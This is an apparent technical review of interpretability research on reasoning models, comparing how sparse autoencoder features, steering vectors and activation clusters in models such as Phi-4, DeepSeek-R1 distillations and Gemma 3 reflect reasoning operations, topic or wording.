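GPT-4o named the clusters after reading 50 tokens from each, with 15 tokens of context on either side. The researchers also named some themselves. Among 46 clusters from Phi-4-Reasoning's responses, they found one for choosing the nearest neighbour, one that comes just before a new route and one for adding up distances. A language model judged eight of the 46 to be linguistic, such as clusters for punctuation or city names. That count is generous to the method, which groups single tokens and so can produce a cluster as narrow as a plus sign. The other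 38 clusters include three for addition and one labelled "Equality check in arithmetic operations".

The clusters depend on more than the tokens. One of them, which the researchers call "compare or verify", is mostly active on the total length of a route, but only on totals that tend to come just before a comparison or a check. GPT-4o's label for the cluster, "Proposed alternative routes", doesn't capture this. Another cluster is active before the model writes the distance between two cities without naming them first. In that case, the model has to work out which pair comes next before it can look up the number. The cluster is inactive when the model has already written the pair, a difference that a reader could easily miss. However, the model also formats the sum differently in the two cases, so the cluster might reflect the layout.

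### What happened when the researchers injected the vectors

Lippl and colleagues then tested whether the clusters correspond to operations. For each cluster $c$, they computed a vector from 35 attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between tokens:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{35} \sum_{h} \bar{z}_h(c)$$

where $\bar{z}_h(c)$ is the average output of head $h$ on the tokens in the cluster. They added the vector to Phi-4's activations while it worked on the problem and measured six signs of the expected behaviours, which they call "behavioral hallmarks".

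The table shows the change from normal output. The "best setting" column gives the largest effect across six layers and a range of strengths. The next column gives that effect minus the largest effect of adding the same vector at the very end of the model, where it can only make particular tokens more likely. The last column uses layer 17 and one strength throughout.

| Hallmark and its vector | Best setting | Minus effect at the end of the model | Fixed setting |
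|---|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest-neighbour routes (nearest neighbour) | +56.1% | +33.2% | +0.7% |
| Number of different routes (generate path) | +143.9% | +73.9% | +58.4% |
| Position of first distance sum (compute distance) | −86.5% | −44.8% | −85.9% |
| Position of final answer (final answer) | −81.5% | −63.5% | −60.5% |
| Verification words (compare or verify 2) | +706.5% | +516.3% | −26.1% |
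| Comparison words (compare or verify) | +1,103.7% | +1,059.8% | +30.5% |

In the best settings, the strongest effect on each hallmark came from a vector with a matching name. The results for routes are the most convincing because the researchers checked the cities in each route, and a model can't produce more nearest-neighbour routes just by changing its phrasing. However, the effect on these routes almost disappears at layer 17, and Lippl and colleagues found that it is stronger in earlier layers.

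The largest effects are the weakest evidence because they were measured by counting words. In its best setting, the "compare or verify 2" vector greatly increased the number of verification words, but the number of different routes fell by 97.7% and the first distance sum came much later. The model could have been checking totals already in the text, or just repeating words associated with checking. For the other "compare or verify" vector, the researchers built a substitute using only the 100 tokens that the original made most likely. The substitute increased comparison words by 2,458.5%, more than twice as much as the original, so vocabulary is enough to explain the main effect of the cluster that looked most like a hidden operation. For nearest-neighbour routes, however, a similar substitute had less than half the effect of the original.

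The vectors also overlap, perhaps because each $v_c$ is a plain average, so every vector keeps whatever is common to all tokens in a response. A difference of means would remove what the two sets of examples have in common. In the best settings, all six vectors made the first distance sum come earlier, by 29.8% to 86.5%.

This also makes the results across tasks harder to interpret. Lippl and colleagues took vectors for solving equations, verification, planning the final answer and spatial reasoning from AIME mathematics problems, and injected them while Phi-4 worked on routes. All four significantly increased the number of routes and the share that followed the nearest-neighbour heuristic. If the vectors for solving equations and planning an answer have the same effect as the one for spatial reasoning, they may all make the model more thorough in general.

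Vectors in another experiment had more specific effects. A vector for naming the first city in a route made Phi-4 mention the first city more often, but not the last, and a vector for the last city did the reverse. However, the researchers got these vectors from small exercises they had designed for the purpose, not from clusters. They did the same when they tested combining vectors. When they added a vector for finding the end of a path to one for comparing rewards, Llama-3-8B could do a task that required both, almost as well as if it had seen examples. This worked in some other models but not all.

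### The step-level SAE: Keeping only what a step adds

An ordinary SAE has to rebuild the whole activation, including the topic and everything the model remembers from earlier steps. Yang and colleagues wanted features for only the new information. Their encoder, which starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, reads the earlier steps and the current one and produces a sparse code. A second copy, the decoder, receives the earlier steps and the code and has to write out the current step. Training minimises

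$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P(t_i \mid C, \hat{h}, t_{<i}) + \lambda \lVert \hat{h} \rVert_1$$

$C$ is the earlier text, $\hat{h}$ is the code, and $t_1, \dots, t_L$ are the tokens of the step. The first term is large if the decoder assigns low probability to the correct tokens. The second term grows with the size of the code, so training pushes the encoder to leave out anything that the decoder can get from the earlier text.

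In the 17 × 6 trace, the numbers in "Dividing back, 102 / 6 = 17" all appear earlier, so the code could leave them out and hold something closer to "check by division". This is a promising way to find operations, because whether a step is a check depends on its relation to earlier steps. But the decoder also has to reproduce the exact words, so if the earlier text doesn't show whether the step will start with "Dividing back" or "To confirm", the code has to hold that too.

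Yang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict properties of a step from its code. They compared the classifiers with a baseline that always guesses the most common answer or the average. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the classifier as uncertain as it is.

| Property | Baseline | Best token-level SAE | Step-level SAE (Qwen / Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
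| Correctness, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% / 80.6% |
| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% / 86.2% |
| Fits the earlier steps, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% / 71.9% |
| Error in step length, GSM8K | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 / 2.0 |
| Perplexity of first token, GSM8K | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 / 2.7 |

The largest gains by far are for the length and first token of the step. That makes sense because the decoder needs both to start and end the step, but neither is a reasoning operation. The code is also better at showing whether a step fits the earlier ones, which supports the design. An ordinary SAE with a network that combines its features over the whole step does slightly better on correctness for the harder MATH-500 problems.

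These results are better evidence of what can be learned from a finished step than of what information the model had before writing it. The encoder receives the finished step as input, and it is a retrained copy that processes solutions from existing datasets. Yang and colleagues, however, take the results as a sign that language models have some information about whether a step will be correct before they write it.

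The information about correctness is somewhat useful for choosing among a model's answers. When small models' answers were decided by a vote among 16 attempts, giving more weight to attempts that looked correct raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of arithmetic problems. With a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, it helped on only one of three harder tests, and the gain there was one question.

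Yang and colleagues tested whether the code leaves out the earlier text by encoding a step in its own context and having the decoder write it out in a different one. Language models then rated, from 1 to 5, how independent the result was of the original context. The averages were between 4.91 and 4.99. But these judges had instructions to give even nonsense a high score, as long as it didn't repeat the original context. So the test shows that the code carries little of that context, but not that it carries the reasoning.

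The codes are also less sparse than the name suggests. In the Qwen version, an average of about 260 of the 896 entries (29%) are active, compared with three in the SAEs of Venhoff and colleagues. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues say that entries shared between steps mainly hold style, while entries unique to a step hold its reasoning. They illustrate this with two cases, in which changing the shared entries altered the wording and swapping the unique ones altered the order of operations. If this holds more generally, it would be useful for separating wording from reasoning within a code, but two cases aren't enough to tell.

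Finally, Yang and colleagues looked for text patterns that predict when each entry is active and used Gemini-3-Pro to give the patterns short names. On GSM8K, "reasoning" patterns made up 40.4% of the total in the Llama version and about 20% in the Qwen version. The patterns predicted the activity of entries with an $F_1$ of 0.79 in the Qwen version. Yang and colleagues count this in the method's favour because it means the entries are easy to interpret. But the predictions use only wording, so the entries that are easiest to name this way may be the ones that depend most on particular phrases.

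## The case that activation features detect wording

An SAE feature that only detects the word "Wait" would be active on "Wait, let me write that neatly" in the 17 × 6 trace, where the model doesn't check anything. Researchers can easily mistake such a feature for a reasoning feature. Some search for features that are active around words like "wait", and others search for features that are more active on reasoning traces than on other text. A feature that only detects a word can pass either test.

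### Choosing features by a vocabulary

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, hypothesize that certain words mark the moments when a model reasons. They looked for words that were much more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's traces than in ordinary worked solutions to the same problems. After removing words that are common in books, they chose ten. They associate "perhaps" with uncertainty, "however" with reflection and "alternatively" with exploration.

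They then trained an SAE with 65,536 entries on layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and gave each feature $i$ a ReasonScore:

$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i(R)}{\sum_j \mu_j(R)}\,H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i(\bar{R})}{\sum_j \mu_j(\bar{R})}$$

Here $\mu_i(R)$ is the feature's average activation near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three after it, and $\mu_i(\bar{R})$ is its average everywhere else. $H_i$ is 0 if the feature responds to only one of the ten words and 1 if it responds equally to all of them. A feature that accounts for 1% of all activation near the words and 0.2% elsewhere scores 0.8% if it responds equally to all ten. If it responds only to "wait", the first term is zero and it scores −0.2%.

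So the score excludes detectors of a single word, but a feature that responds to hedging words in general would score very high. Galichin and colleagues read examples of each of the 200 highest-scoring features and judged that 46 represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Galichin and colleagues tested whether these features affect reasoning by adding each one's direction to the model's activations. In their abstract, they report that this improved accuracy by 2.2% and made traces 20.5% longer. Both figures come from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, but from different features. The feature that improved accuracy most raised it from 93.2% to 95.4% and made traces only about 5% longer. The one that made traces 20.5% longer raised accuracy by 0.8 points. The gains may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers had used accuracy on MATH-500 to choose which features to test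 further. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the best feature raised accuracy from 53.3% to 66.7%, or four more problems, with slightly shorter traces.

Better evidence comes from a comparison with Llama-3.1-8B, the ordinary model that the reasoning model was made from. Galichin and colleagues started with an SAE trained on the ordinary model and ordinary text, then trained it further on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted each of the 46 features as present if the new SAE had a direction whose cosine similarity to that feature was at least 0.7. Only 4% of the features were present when the ordinary model processed reasoning traces, compared with 51–60% when the reasoning model processed them.

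This is hard to explain if the features only detect words, because the ordinary model was given the same words. But training can also change the direction in which a model represents a word, which would make a word detector look like a new feature. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss features for this reason.

### A constant cue and varied content

Ma and colleagues base their theoretical argument, that a sparse code keeps cues more easily than reasoning, on a simple model of the activation at a reasoning step:

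$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a cue, such as the word "wait", and $a$ is its strength. The random vector $g$ represents the content of the reasoning, which differs each time. It is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions and has an average energy, or squared length, of 1. The content is scaled by $b$, so its average energy is $b^2$.

They also assume a perfect dictionary $W$ that contains all $k$ directions, each at right angles to the others. The SAE chooses its scores $z$ to minimise

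$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The second term, called an L1 penalty, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values of the scores. It moves every score towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any score smaller than that becomes exactly zero. The cue is reduced only once, while the content is reduced by up to $\lambda/2$ in every direction it is spread over. The more directions there are, the smaller each of the content's scores is to begin with, and with enough directions nearly all of them fall below $\lambda/2$ and become zero.

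The theorem puts a limit on how much of the content's energy survives, as a share of $b^2$:

$$\Psi(u) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The number $u$ is the cutoff divided by the typical size of a content score. If $\lambda/b = 0.5$, then $u = \sqrt{k-1}/4$. With 64 content directions, $u = 2$ and the limit is $0.798 \times 0.135 / 2$, or about 5.4%. The last column of the table comes from an exact formula for the expected share, which is also in the proof.

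| Content directions | $u$ | At most | Exact expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 64 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 144 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

A cue with the same total energy as the content ($a = b$) keeps 56% of that energy in all three cases. Ma and colleagues prove a similar but weaker result for Top-K SAEs, which Venhoff and colleagues use. With three active entries and 144 content directions, at most 28% of the content's energy survives.

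The theorem shows that a sparse code favours whatever stays constant, but the constant part need not be a word. Suppose a model's activations contain the same "checking" direction whenever it checks a result, however it words the check. That direction would take the place of $v_1$, the varied wording would take the place of $g$, and the SAE would keep the operation and discard the words. Ma and colleagues assume that the content has no constant part, which is close to the point in dispute. They describe the theory as motivation for their experiments, which matter more.

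### Inserting the words into ordinary text

Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must stay inactive when typical reasoning phrases appear in other text, stay active when reasoning is reworded, and be much more active on reasoning than on other text. They used the third criterion to choose candidates. For each SAE, they compared activations on 1,000 reasoning traces and 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of general text, and kept the 100 features with the largest difference. They measured the difference by Cohen's $d$, the gap between two averages in units of standard deviation. They repeated this in 22 configurations, covering six models, several layers, two sets of reasoning traces and three ways of ranking the features. The SAEs included the one from Galichin and colleagues.

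To test whether typical phrases activate the candidate features, they found the tokens on which each feature was most active and inserted a few of them into passages from the Pile, usually three tokens in a passage of 64. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as placing them at the start or replacing random words, and recorded the largest effect.

A reported 45–90% of the candidates became more active in the 14 main configurations, and 43–96% did in the other eight. But these figures include small effects, with $d$ as low as 0.2. Large effects, with $d$ of at least 0.8, occurred in 23–66% of candidates in the main configurations and in at most 8% in the two older Gemma 2 models. So there is strong evidence that many features detect words, but how many depends heavily on the model.

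For one layer of Gemma-3-12B, Ma and colleagues also compared the size of the activations. The average after the insertion was close to the average on real reasoning (550 against 558, with 417 on ordinary passages), but the median was less than half as large (69 against 144, with 26 on ordinary passages).

A feature could also respond to an inserted "Wait" because it represents that a change of approach is likely. The model has learned that the word often introduces a second look at something, and it may apply this even in the middle of a web page about gardening. The test can't distinguish such a feature from one that detects only the word.

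### Searching for counterexamples

In the main configurations, 364 candidates hardly responded to inserted words, and Ma and colleagues tested 248 of them with a second method. For each feature, they gave Gemini 3 Pro its strongest tokens and some reasoning samples that activated it, and asked for a hypothesis about what the feature detects. In each round, Gemini then wrote five passages that fit the hypothesis but contained no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning samples.

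A passage counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on reasoning. A paraphrase counted against it if the activation fell below 5% of that maximum. The search ended after finding three such passages and three such paraphrases, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified none of the 248 features as genuine, nor any of another 126 from the remaining configurations.

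One feature in Gemma-3-4B that looked like a feature for dividing a problem into parts seems to respond to wording instead. It was active on reasoning such as "I first need to break down the overall problem into smaller subproblems", but it was also strongly active on a description of a corporate safety manual that sorts risks to "break down the emergency protocols into distinct action plans". It was inactive when Gemini reworded the original reasoning as "I will split the big task into smaller bits", even though the operation is the same.

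Other counterexamples are less fair. One feature was active when the model planned an answer about the ethics of AI, with phrases such as "First, I should consider". Gemini paraphrased this as a claim that ethical risks are greatest during data collection. The paraphrase contains no plan, so a planning feature should be inactive on it. Many of the supposedly non-reasoning passages also contain plans. In one, someone ironing shirts decides to press the collars separately and to spray the cuffs first. Ma and colleagues count this passage as a counterexample because it describes a physical task, but a planning feature should arguably respond to any plan.

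A further result supports their conclusion without relying on Gemini's judgement. In the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the 100 features they chose using mathematics traces were also among the 100 they chose using traces on general questions. If the method were finding features for reasoning in general, the two sets should overlap much more. The low overlap doesn't rule out features for specific operations, since mathematics and general questions may call for different operations.

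Steering didn't support the candidate features either. Ma and colleagues amplified the three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B, one at a time. None improved accuracy on AIME 2024 or the science questions of GPQA Diamond, and one lowered GPQA Diamond accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. Ma and colleagues don't rely on this result, because a feature can change a model's accuracy without representing reasoning.

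### What carries over to small sentence-level schemes

Ma and colleagues tested single features from token-level dictionaries with 16,384 to 65,536 entries. Venhoff and colleagues used small sentence-level SAEs, and these differences matter for the result.

A large dictionary has room for an entry that detects "First, I need to", and Ma and colleagues found two features that seem to do this. The small dictionaries are unlikely to have entries that narrow, although a stock phrase that makes up half of a sentence can still influence them.

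The comparison with the Pile probably matters even more. Reasoning traces differ from web text in many ways unrelated to reasoning, such as the frequent use of "I need to" and "I should". Gemini's descriptions of the 20 features published in full are mostly about this first-person planning style. Venhoff and colleagues trained their SAEs only on reasoning traces, where this style is common, so it distinguishes sentences less, though the word "Wait" still sets some apart.

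Ma and colleagues also cut every text to its first 64 tokens. Checks and changes of approach tend to come later in a trace, so many of their candidate features may detect how a trace begins.

For these reasons, the result doesn't refute the small schemes, but it removes a common argument for them. A category can have a sensible name and examples and still depend on a phrase, as the "break down" feature does. The descriptions Venhoff and colleagues obtained from o4-mini rest on the same kind of evidence as the descriptions that failed here. Nobody seems to have run both tests on a small sentence-level scheme.

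### Is the paraphrase test too strict?

Ma and colleagues don't report a positive control, such as a feature known to track a meaning that passes their tests. Without one, it is hard to know whether the features failed because they detect wording or because almost any SAE feature would fail.

Other research shows that ordinary features often fail to respond to similar text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new texts like those that activate a feature, then counted how often the feature was active on them. Some easily interpreted features were active on only a moderate or small share of the new texts.

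Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how paraphrasing affects Top-K SAEs for GPT-2, a small and much older model. Common features stayed active in 96–100% of cases, but rare features, active on 0.5–5% of inputs, stayed active in only 59–65%. The main cause was the number of features allowed to be active at once. Raising that number from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare features from 65% to 50%, while the size of the dictionary made little difference. When more features are allowed, more of them are only barely strong enough to be included, and a small change in wording is enough to turn them off.

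These figures suggest that finding enough failed paraphrases is easy. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find the required three. If a feature failed to activate on 40% of paraphrases for reasons unrelated to reasoning, and each paraphrase were independent, the first two rounds would produce three failures about 83% of the time.

General instability may explain some of the failures, but it is unlikely to explain why feature after feature fell from near its maximum to almost nothing. Gemini paraphrased the samples on which each feature was most active, and Huang and colleagues found that strongly active features are much more stable. Those furthest above the cutoff dropped out in only 0.6% of cases. The SAE from Galichin and colleagues also has no Top-K cutoff, and its features failed too. Reporting the share of all paraphrases that failed, with the same figure for features unrelated to reasoning,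 would have been more informative.

If anything, the small schemes should do better on a paraphrase test. With 15 entries and three active at a time, the average entry is active on 20% of sentences, well above the range that Huang and colleagues call rare. But a paraphrase keeps the topic, so a category for contract law could pass as easily as one for a kind of reasoning, such as checking.

### Mixed and distributed features

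Ma and colleagues tested whether a single feature represents reasoning and nothing else. A feature that responds to both a cue and the reasoning that goes with it would fail their criteria, even though it carries some information about reasoning. Reasoning could also be spread over many features, or represented in a way that no single direction captures. Ma and colleagues say that their evidence should not be read "as a claim that SAEs cannot represent any reasoning-relevant structure".

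This is largely compatible with methods that combine features, as RISE does for reflection. It is a bigger problem for schemes that name each SAE entry and treat it as a category, because they need each entry to have a clear meaning.

Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, argue that reasoning and form are hard to separate. They suppressed each of the three most active SAE features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it wrote its trace. The model became worse at formatting its mathematics and boxing its final answer. Suppressing one of the features also made it write longer, more repetitive traces with more cue words. They conclude that the same representations support both reasoning and formatting. However, they chose the features for their total activity, and disrupting a very active feature could damage the output in many ways.

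### Features that are active before "wait"

If a feature is active before the model writes "wait", it can't simply be detecting that word in the text. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked for such features in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They used a 32,768-feature crosscoder, an SAE trained on two models at once, here the reasoning model and the ordinary model it came from.

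They cut traces just before "wait" and estimated what each feature contributed to the probability of that word:

$$m_j = M(x) - M(x \mid f_j = 0)$$

$M(x)$ is the probability that the next token is some form of "wait", and the second term is the same probability with feature $j$ switched off. They approximated the difference with attribution patching, the gradient method that Venhoff and colleagues used to choose layers. They then studied the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

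The first group is weak evidence against Ma and colleagues' argument. These features were most active on the words "wait" and "But", and amplifying them often made the model repeat "WaitWait". Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features simply produce the word. A feature that predicts a word is still about wording, even if it doesn't detect the word.

The second group of features lowered the probability, and some were active at the end of a line of reasoning or on a final answer. When Troitskii and colleagues amplified features from this group, the model returned to its initial approach, recalled loosely related facts or expressed uncertainty. They also tried to translate the features into words. The first group translated into "Wait" and similar tokens, but the second showed no clear pattern. This is some evidence that features can affect the course of the reasoning without standing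 for a particular word.

But the evidence is thin. The examples all come from one prompt, which asks for three primes that add up to 100. The "uncertain" continuation mostly repeats "I don't know", a phrase the feature may promote. In a follow-up on 100 mathematics problems, Troitskii and colleagues amplified four features, one at a time. Accuracy stayed close to the original 81% for three and fell to 61% for the fourth, and responses became 21–45% longer. GPT-5-nano rated how well each response showed the intended behaviour, and the averages ranged from 31 to 83 out of 100. Troitskii and colleagues think these ratings are too low.

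A sharper test would compare uses of the same word in different roles, such as the two uses of "wait" described in *Oops, Wait* (2026). In many traces, the probability of the model's eventual answer jumps at some point. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new idea or an objection, as in "Wait, but actually", while afterward it tends to introduce a recheck or a summary, as in "Wait, but let me double-check". A feature that reliably distinguished the two uses would have to detect more than the word itself, though possibly just the words around it.

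### Backtracking without the usual words

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to replying to Ma and colleagues. They accept the criticism of SAEs trained on single tokens and argue that the unit of text causes the problem. Their "Mean-Chunk" SAE uses activations averaged over stretches of 32 to 512 tokens. They trained it on the Pile with activations from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a model without reasoning training, and compared it with two token-level SAEs trained on the same text.

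They had a language model write passages showing one of five relations: backtracking, planning, cause and effect, reasoning from an assumption, and generalising from examples. For each SAE, they used 400 passages per relation to find the feature that best detected it, then fixed that feature and its threshold. The language model then wrote two new versions of each of the remaining 100 passages. One kept the relation but removed the cue words, as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The other kept the cue words but removed the relation.

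The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cues, while both token-level features detected less than 5%. It also stayed mostly inactive on passages that had the cues but no backtracking. Ma and colleagues looked for this result and didn't find it. The result suggests that averaging over a longer stretch of text makes a real difference, which supports sentence-level schemes.

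The size of the gap is partly due to the design. The language model had instructions to remove the words that had triggered the token-level SAEs, so those SAEs were bound to do badly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as a realistic test for finding reasoning that lacks obvious cues. Backtracking also seems a favourable example. Their overall score averages two rates over the five relations: how often a feature detects the relation without cues, and how often it ignores cues without the relation. A feature that never activated would score 50%. The token-level SAEs scored 47% and 26%, and SAEs also trained to predict a neighbouring stretch of text scored 59–64%, which is better than 50% but not by a wide margin.

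The passages are also stories and descriptions in which someone else changes a plan. A feature that is active when the model reads about such a change may not be active when the model changes its own approach mid-calculation. The Mean-Chunk SAE has 65,536 entries, as many as the SAE from Galichin and colleagues. The experiment therefore supports averaging, but not dictionaries as small as those of Venhoff and colleagues, which had no separate entry for backtracking.

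## Whether activation clusters follow topic, wording or way of solving

Inserting cue words and searching for counterexamples test only one feature at a time. A scheme could contain a few features that depend on phrases and still divide most of a trace by what the steps do. To evaluate the whole scheme, researchers have to compare all of its clusters and identify what the members of each one share. The members may share a reasoning operation, a topic, similar wording or, when each member is a complete solution, a way of solving the problem. These possibilities are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. For example, sentences that recall a legal rule are all about law and often begin in similar ways.

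### What the nine published schemes name

In their 2026 paper, Venhoff and colleagues list 105 categories for nine models, each with o4-mini's description and one of the sentences that activate it most strongly. The table sorts these categories into topics, wording and operations. A category counts as a topic if its title or description limits it to one field of study, such as law. It counts as wording if its description defines it as headings or as stock phrases like "Let me think." All others count as operations, including those whose sentences only announce a step.

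| Model | Layer | Operation | Of which only announce a step | Topic | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 8 of 24 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| ORZ-1.5B | 4 of 28 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ORZ-7B | 20 of 28 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ORZ-32B | 27 of 64 | 12 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 28 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6 of 32 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 38 of 48 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
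| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 27 of 64 | 14 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| QwQ-32B | 27 of 64 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 92 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

Of the 105 categories, 92 name an operation. But o4-mini wrote the titles from a prompt that presupposed a function for each cluster, so they probably lean towards operations. The prompt also included an instruction to list words and phrases that the examples have in common, which is why so many descriptions list phrases such as "I should also consider". These phrases are therefore weak evidence that the clusters follow wording. The example sentences are more informative because the SAE's scores determined their ranking.

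The exam questions cover law, medicine, economics and physics. If the clusters generally followed subject matter, some categories should be limited to medicine, economics or physics, but none are. Law is the main exception. Seven of the nine lists have a category for law alone, and the other two each have a general category with a legal sentence as its example.

In four of the seven law categories, the example doesn't match the category's title. The example for "Legal Findings and Conclusions" in ORZ-0.5B only restates the case, in which a buyer has sued a seller and the seller wants advice about arbitration. QwQ-32B's example for "Applying Legal Rules to Facts" states a rule without applying it, while the examples for two categories about recalling legal rules apply them to a dispute. One example per category is limited evidence, but sentences about law seem to cluster together whatever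 their role in the reasoning. ORZ-32B's categories also separate recall by subject, with one for legal doctrines, one for thinkers and their works, and one for facts mostly from anatomy and chemistry.

Other categories seem to differ mainly in notation. ORZ-7B has one called "Performing Calculation Steps", with the example "Now, perform the multiplication:", and another called "Calculation Steps", which contains the numbers themselves. ORZ-32B has a similar pair. A person would probably label both categories in each pair as calculation. Announcing a calculation and doing it may be different operations in the model, but the SAE could also have separated words from symbols.

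Three of the nine schemes come from the earliest layer that Venhoff and colleagues tried. This was layer 4 in the table's two 1.5-billion-parameter models, which have 28 layers each, and layer 6 in the 8-billion-parameter model. They had avoided early layers in their 2025 paper because vectors from those layers resembled single tokens, so an average over a sentence at layer 4 may depend heavily on which words the sentence contains. Choosing a later layer doesn't remove the problem, since "Metacognitive Markers", a category of phrases like "Hmm" and "Let me think", comes from layer 38 of 48.

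### Clustering complete solutions

In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues tested whether models group mathematics problems by topic or by "reasoning approach", meaning a reusable way of solving problems, such as listing every case or isolating one variable. They used eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, including three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and five ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each model solved 3,800 problems from five sources: generated exercises (DeepMind Mathematics), word problems (GSM8K and MathQA) and competition problems (MATH and NuminaMath).

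After a model had written a solution, the researchers ran it again on the same text and recorded three numbers for each part of the network, or module. One is the average size of the module's activations:

$$a_m = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \frac{\lVert h_{m,t} \rVert_1}{d_m}$$

Here $R$ is the set of tokens in the solution, and $h_{m,t}$ is the activation of module $m$ at token $t$, which has $d_m$ entries. Another is the root mean square of the same activations, which gives more weight to large values. The last one multiplies $a_m$ by a gradient:

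$$\iota_m = a_m \cdot \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_m} \mathcal{L}_R \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta_m \rVert_2}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}_R$ is high when the model predicts its own solution poorly, and the gradient measures how sensitive that loss is to the module's parameters $\theta_m$. The numbers for all modules are joined to form the solution's "signature". The researchers compressed the signatures to 20 dimensions and grouped them by k-means, separately for each model and source, which gave 225 clusters.

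Each entry in a signature measures how strongly a module responds on average. It leaves out the direction of the module's activations, which SAE features and steering vectors depend on. A signature also describes a whole solution, combining planning, calculating and checking into a single point. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about schemes that sort individual sentences.

In all 40 combinations of model and source, the clusters had a higher silhouette score than 200 random groupings with the same cluster sizes. This is a very weak test because k-means groups nearby points, so it would beat random groupings even on points scattered evenly over a square, which have no real clusters. The average score was 0.204, while clusters are typically well separated above 0.5, according to *Learning How to Cube* (2026). The researchers also used this score to choose the number of clusters,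 from 5 to 12. For MATH they chose the minimum of 5 in all eight models, so fewer clusters might have fitted better.

Activations of single sentences may also form loose groups. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) averaged the activations over each sentence in traces from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters only where points are dense, labelled 77.1% of the sentences as noise. K-means cannot leave points out, so it assigned every sentence to one of 12 clusters. Categories can still be useful when they divide a continuum, as colour names do, but then their boundaries depend a lot on the method.

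### Topic in the activations and in the text

Goudarzi and colleagues call a cluster topic-pure if more than 70% of its solutions come from one topic, such as geometry. They also clustered the text of the same solutions, using word statistics that give more weight to words rare elsewhere. The adjusted Rand index in the table measures how closely the clusters match the topics, with 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance.

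| Clusters built from | Topic-pure | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| Activation signatures | 36.9% | 0.10 |
| Text of the solutions | 81.8% | 0.38 |

GSM8K has only one topic, so all 43 of its activation clusters are automatically topic-pure. Without them, the share of activation clusters that are topic-pure falls to 22.0%. If the text clustering also produced 43 clusters for GSM8K, its share without them would be about 77%, so the gap between text and activations would be larger. On the two sets of competition problems, only one of 86 activation clusters is topic-pure.

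This is good evidence that the signatures don't simply reflect topic, but much weaker evidence that they reflect approach. Random groups of competition problems would almost never cover a single topic either, and clusters based on solution length could produce the same result.

The comparison is also limited evidence about text in general, because word statistics naturally separate solutions that mention triangles from solutions that mention primes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reduces this effect by replacing every number with the same placeholder before clustering, so that the groups depend on the role of a statement and not on its particular numbers. A stronger baseline would remove subject words as well, or use text embeddings, which are vectors from a language model trained to place texts with similar meanings close together.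 Goudarzi and colleagues didn't report either baseline.

### Do the clusters share an approach?

To find out what the solutions in each activation cluster have in common, the researchers showed the five nearest the cluster's centre to two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. A cluster passed if the judge could name a specific approach that at least four of the five solutions followed. Vague labels such as "algebraic manipulation" and labels that only repeated the topic didn't count. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 82% of the clusters and GPT-5.4 passed 77%. As a control, the judges saw 80 sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters in the same source, and passed 6% and 11% of these, respectively.

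One MATH cluster includes solutions to problems about trigonometry, a trapezoid, a cubic equation, isosceles triangles and sums of digits. According to the researchers, all five solutions turn the conditions into equations, eliminate variables and solve what remains. In a GSM8K cluster, the solutions calculate several quantities in turn, then combine them. The MATH cluster does group different topics, but the shared approach is broad enough to describe many competition solutions.

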